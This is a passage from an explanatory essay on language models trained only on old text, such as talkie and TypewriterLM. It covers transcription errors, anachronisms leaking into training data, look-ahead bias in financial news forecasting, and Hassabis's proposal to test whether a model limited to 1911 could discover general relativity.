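One difference is text quality. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so software had to transcribe scanned pages, and it makes many mistakes. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "everything" became "everytliinff". Levine and colleagues trained models on machine and human transcriptions of the same texts. With the same amount of computation, models trained on the machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of those trained on the human ones, averaged over 63 tests. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. The damage could be worse for programming than for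 most subjects, because one wrong character can break a program and a model trained on garbled text may be less likely to copy punctuation exactly.

The subject matter differs too, and models may also differ in how much practice they have had at answering questions. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models represent the past, shows that results can depend heavily on the form of a test. When the models only had to assign probabilities to given answers, talkie's base version, which has had no post-training, did best in every category. When they had to write the answers themselves, it scored 20.3 on the knowledge questions, while Qwen2.5 7B, a model about half its size, scored 25.5. HumanEval also requires written answers, so a vintage model's low score may partly reflect a general difficulty with writing them.

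A better control for exposure to programming would be a model trained on FineWeb with all code and writing about computers removed. Researchers could also add a known amount of Python to the old corpus and retrain talkie, which would keep the transcription errors the same in both models.

### How later text gets in

Vintage models are contamination-free "by construction", as Levine and colleagues put it, only if all their training text is as old as its label says. Some modern documents carry the wrong date. Old books may come with a later editor's introduction or footnotes. Libraries add stamps and catalogue entries, and Luo and colleagues report that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 writes "Digitized by Google". Newer transcription systems that use language models make fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts into old pages.

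To filter the corpus, the talkie team built a classifier that looks for anachronistic runs of words in each document, but it missed some anachronisms. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The model could sometimes answer questions from the 1950s, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on reporting by *Nature*.

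The team also measured the model's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature. Surprise here is the average loss used in membership tests, but calculated per byte (roughly, per letter) instead of per token, so that researchers can compare models that split text differently. It rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

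The rise suggests that the cutoff mostly worked. It may have started slowly because the world of the 1930s still resembled the one in the corpus, making events easier to predict, or because some text about those events was in the training data. Averages over a decade can't distinguish between these explanations, and a handful of stray documents can easily go unnoticed in them.

Luo and colleagues ran a similar test with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines and included a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, as a control. The date-limited models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while Llama's probabilities stayed comparatively flat. Llama's result makes it unlikely that descriptions of recent events are harder for any model to predict.

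Post-training also brings in modern influence. The talkie team began with questions and answers based on old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias. They then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the model's replies, and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in numbered lists like those on modern websites. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's preferences inevitably shape the model, and hope to use vintage models as judges in future.

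Luo and colleagues took a stricter approach with their TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model whose training text ends in 1913. In post-training, an answer could use only words from the historical passage it was based on, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". This kept out modern vocabulary, though a modern model still wrote the first thousand instructions, which people then checked.

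None of the post-1930 text reported in talkie concerns programming, and a model that had read much Python would presumably write better programs than these. But outsiders can't search the corpus to check. When the model came out, the programmer Willison (2026) hoped its developers would release the training data too, since all of it is out of copyright.

### Forecasts that already know the future

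Economists use date-limited models for a more practical purpose, to avoid look-ahead bias. To find out whether news predicts share prices, they give a language model old headlines and ask whether each is good or bad for the company. A model trained on later text may draw on what happened next, which would make its forecasts look better than any an investor could have made at the time. This bias is a form of leakage. Telling the model not to use later information doesn't reliably prevent it. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) cites earlier work that found signs of the bias despite such instructions.

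*DatedGPT* (2026) compares models on 61,290 headlines about companies from 2014 to 2024. Each model classified a headline as good, bad or neutral for the share price, and the researchers measured how strongly its ratings predicted the next day's return. The effect is the change in return, in hundredths of a percentage point, for a rise of one standard deviation in the rating:

| Model | Could know later events? | Effect on next-day return |
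|---|---|---|
| PIT-4B | no | 29.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | yes | 35.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | yes | 26.9 |

If Llama 2's lead over PIT-4B came entirely from knowledge of later events, look-ahead bias would account for about a sixth of Llama 2's apparent skill. But Gemma 3 also had knowledge of later events, and it did worse than PIT-4B. The models differ in size, training and cutoff date, so comparing them can't isolate the bias. The results do show that a model without later knowledge can extract a useful signal from the news.

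Comparing models from one series, trained the same way on text up to different dates, comes closer to having an unexposed control. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) made this comparison using trading strategies based on financial news. Models trained on later text performed about as well as models trained only on text available at the time, so look-ahead bias in this task appeared modest.

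This result may not extend to other forecasts. Leakage would help a model predict a one-day share move only if the model had memorized how that share moved after a particular headline, and few texts record that. Many more texts mention who won an election or which bank collapsed, so leakage could distort forecasts of such events much more.

These controls take a lot of work to build because each cutoff date needs its own model. Luo and colleagues describe several families with yearly cutoffs between 2000 and 2024, and the largest model has 4 billion parameters. A small model may have too little knowledge of later events for the bias to show.

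### Could a model limited to 1911 discover general relativity?

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder test. Developers would train a language model on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis sees this as a way to test for artificial general intelligence.

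Talkie can't be used for this test because general relativity was well known by 1930. The closest attempt comes from Michael Hla, an independent researcher, who trained a 3.29-billion-parameter model on text from before 1900. Hla gave it observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. 张 reports that one output suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of the time the model failed, producing plausible but disconnected phrases from old physics.

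Even the successes are hard to interpret. The standard version's training data includes some text from after 1900, according to the page for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a version Hla trained separately to avoid that text. Another version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, was trained to explain why the old physics fails on exactly such observations. Hla also described Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which led towards general relativity. Someone who knows the answer chose these clues, but working out which puzzles mattered was part of the original discovery.

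The failures don't prove much either. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the base version of Hla's model scored 23.9% on ARC-Challenge, the harder set of school science questions, about what guessing would give. A model that can't answer those questions was unlikely to derive a new theory of gravity.

Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that larger language models would fail too. On this view, a model could work out the consequences of Einstein's premises but could not invent the premises, because there was too little data to infer them from and no earlier theory that implied them. Zahavy thinks a model would need to learn from a simulated physical world. The scarcity of data is a good reason to doubt that finding patterns would be enough, but it doesn't show that language models can only find patterns. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.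 The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress, while noting that the AI had combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

A fair test of Hassabis's idea would need a much stronger model with an equally strict cutoff. In April, Levine and colleagues hoped to release a GPT-3-level model that summer, but no larger version of talkie seems to have appeared by early December. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text. The test would also need good coverage of German, the language in which Einstein published, and talkie's corpus is mainly English.
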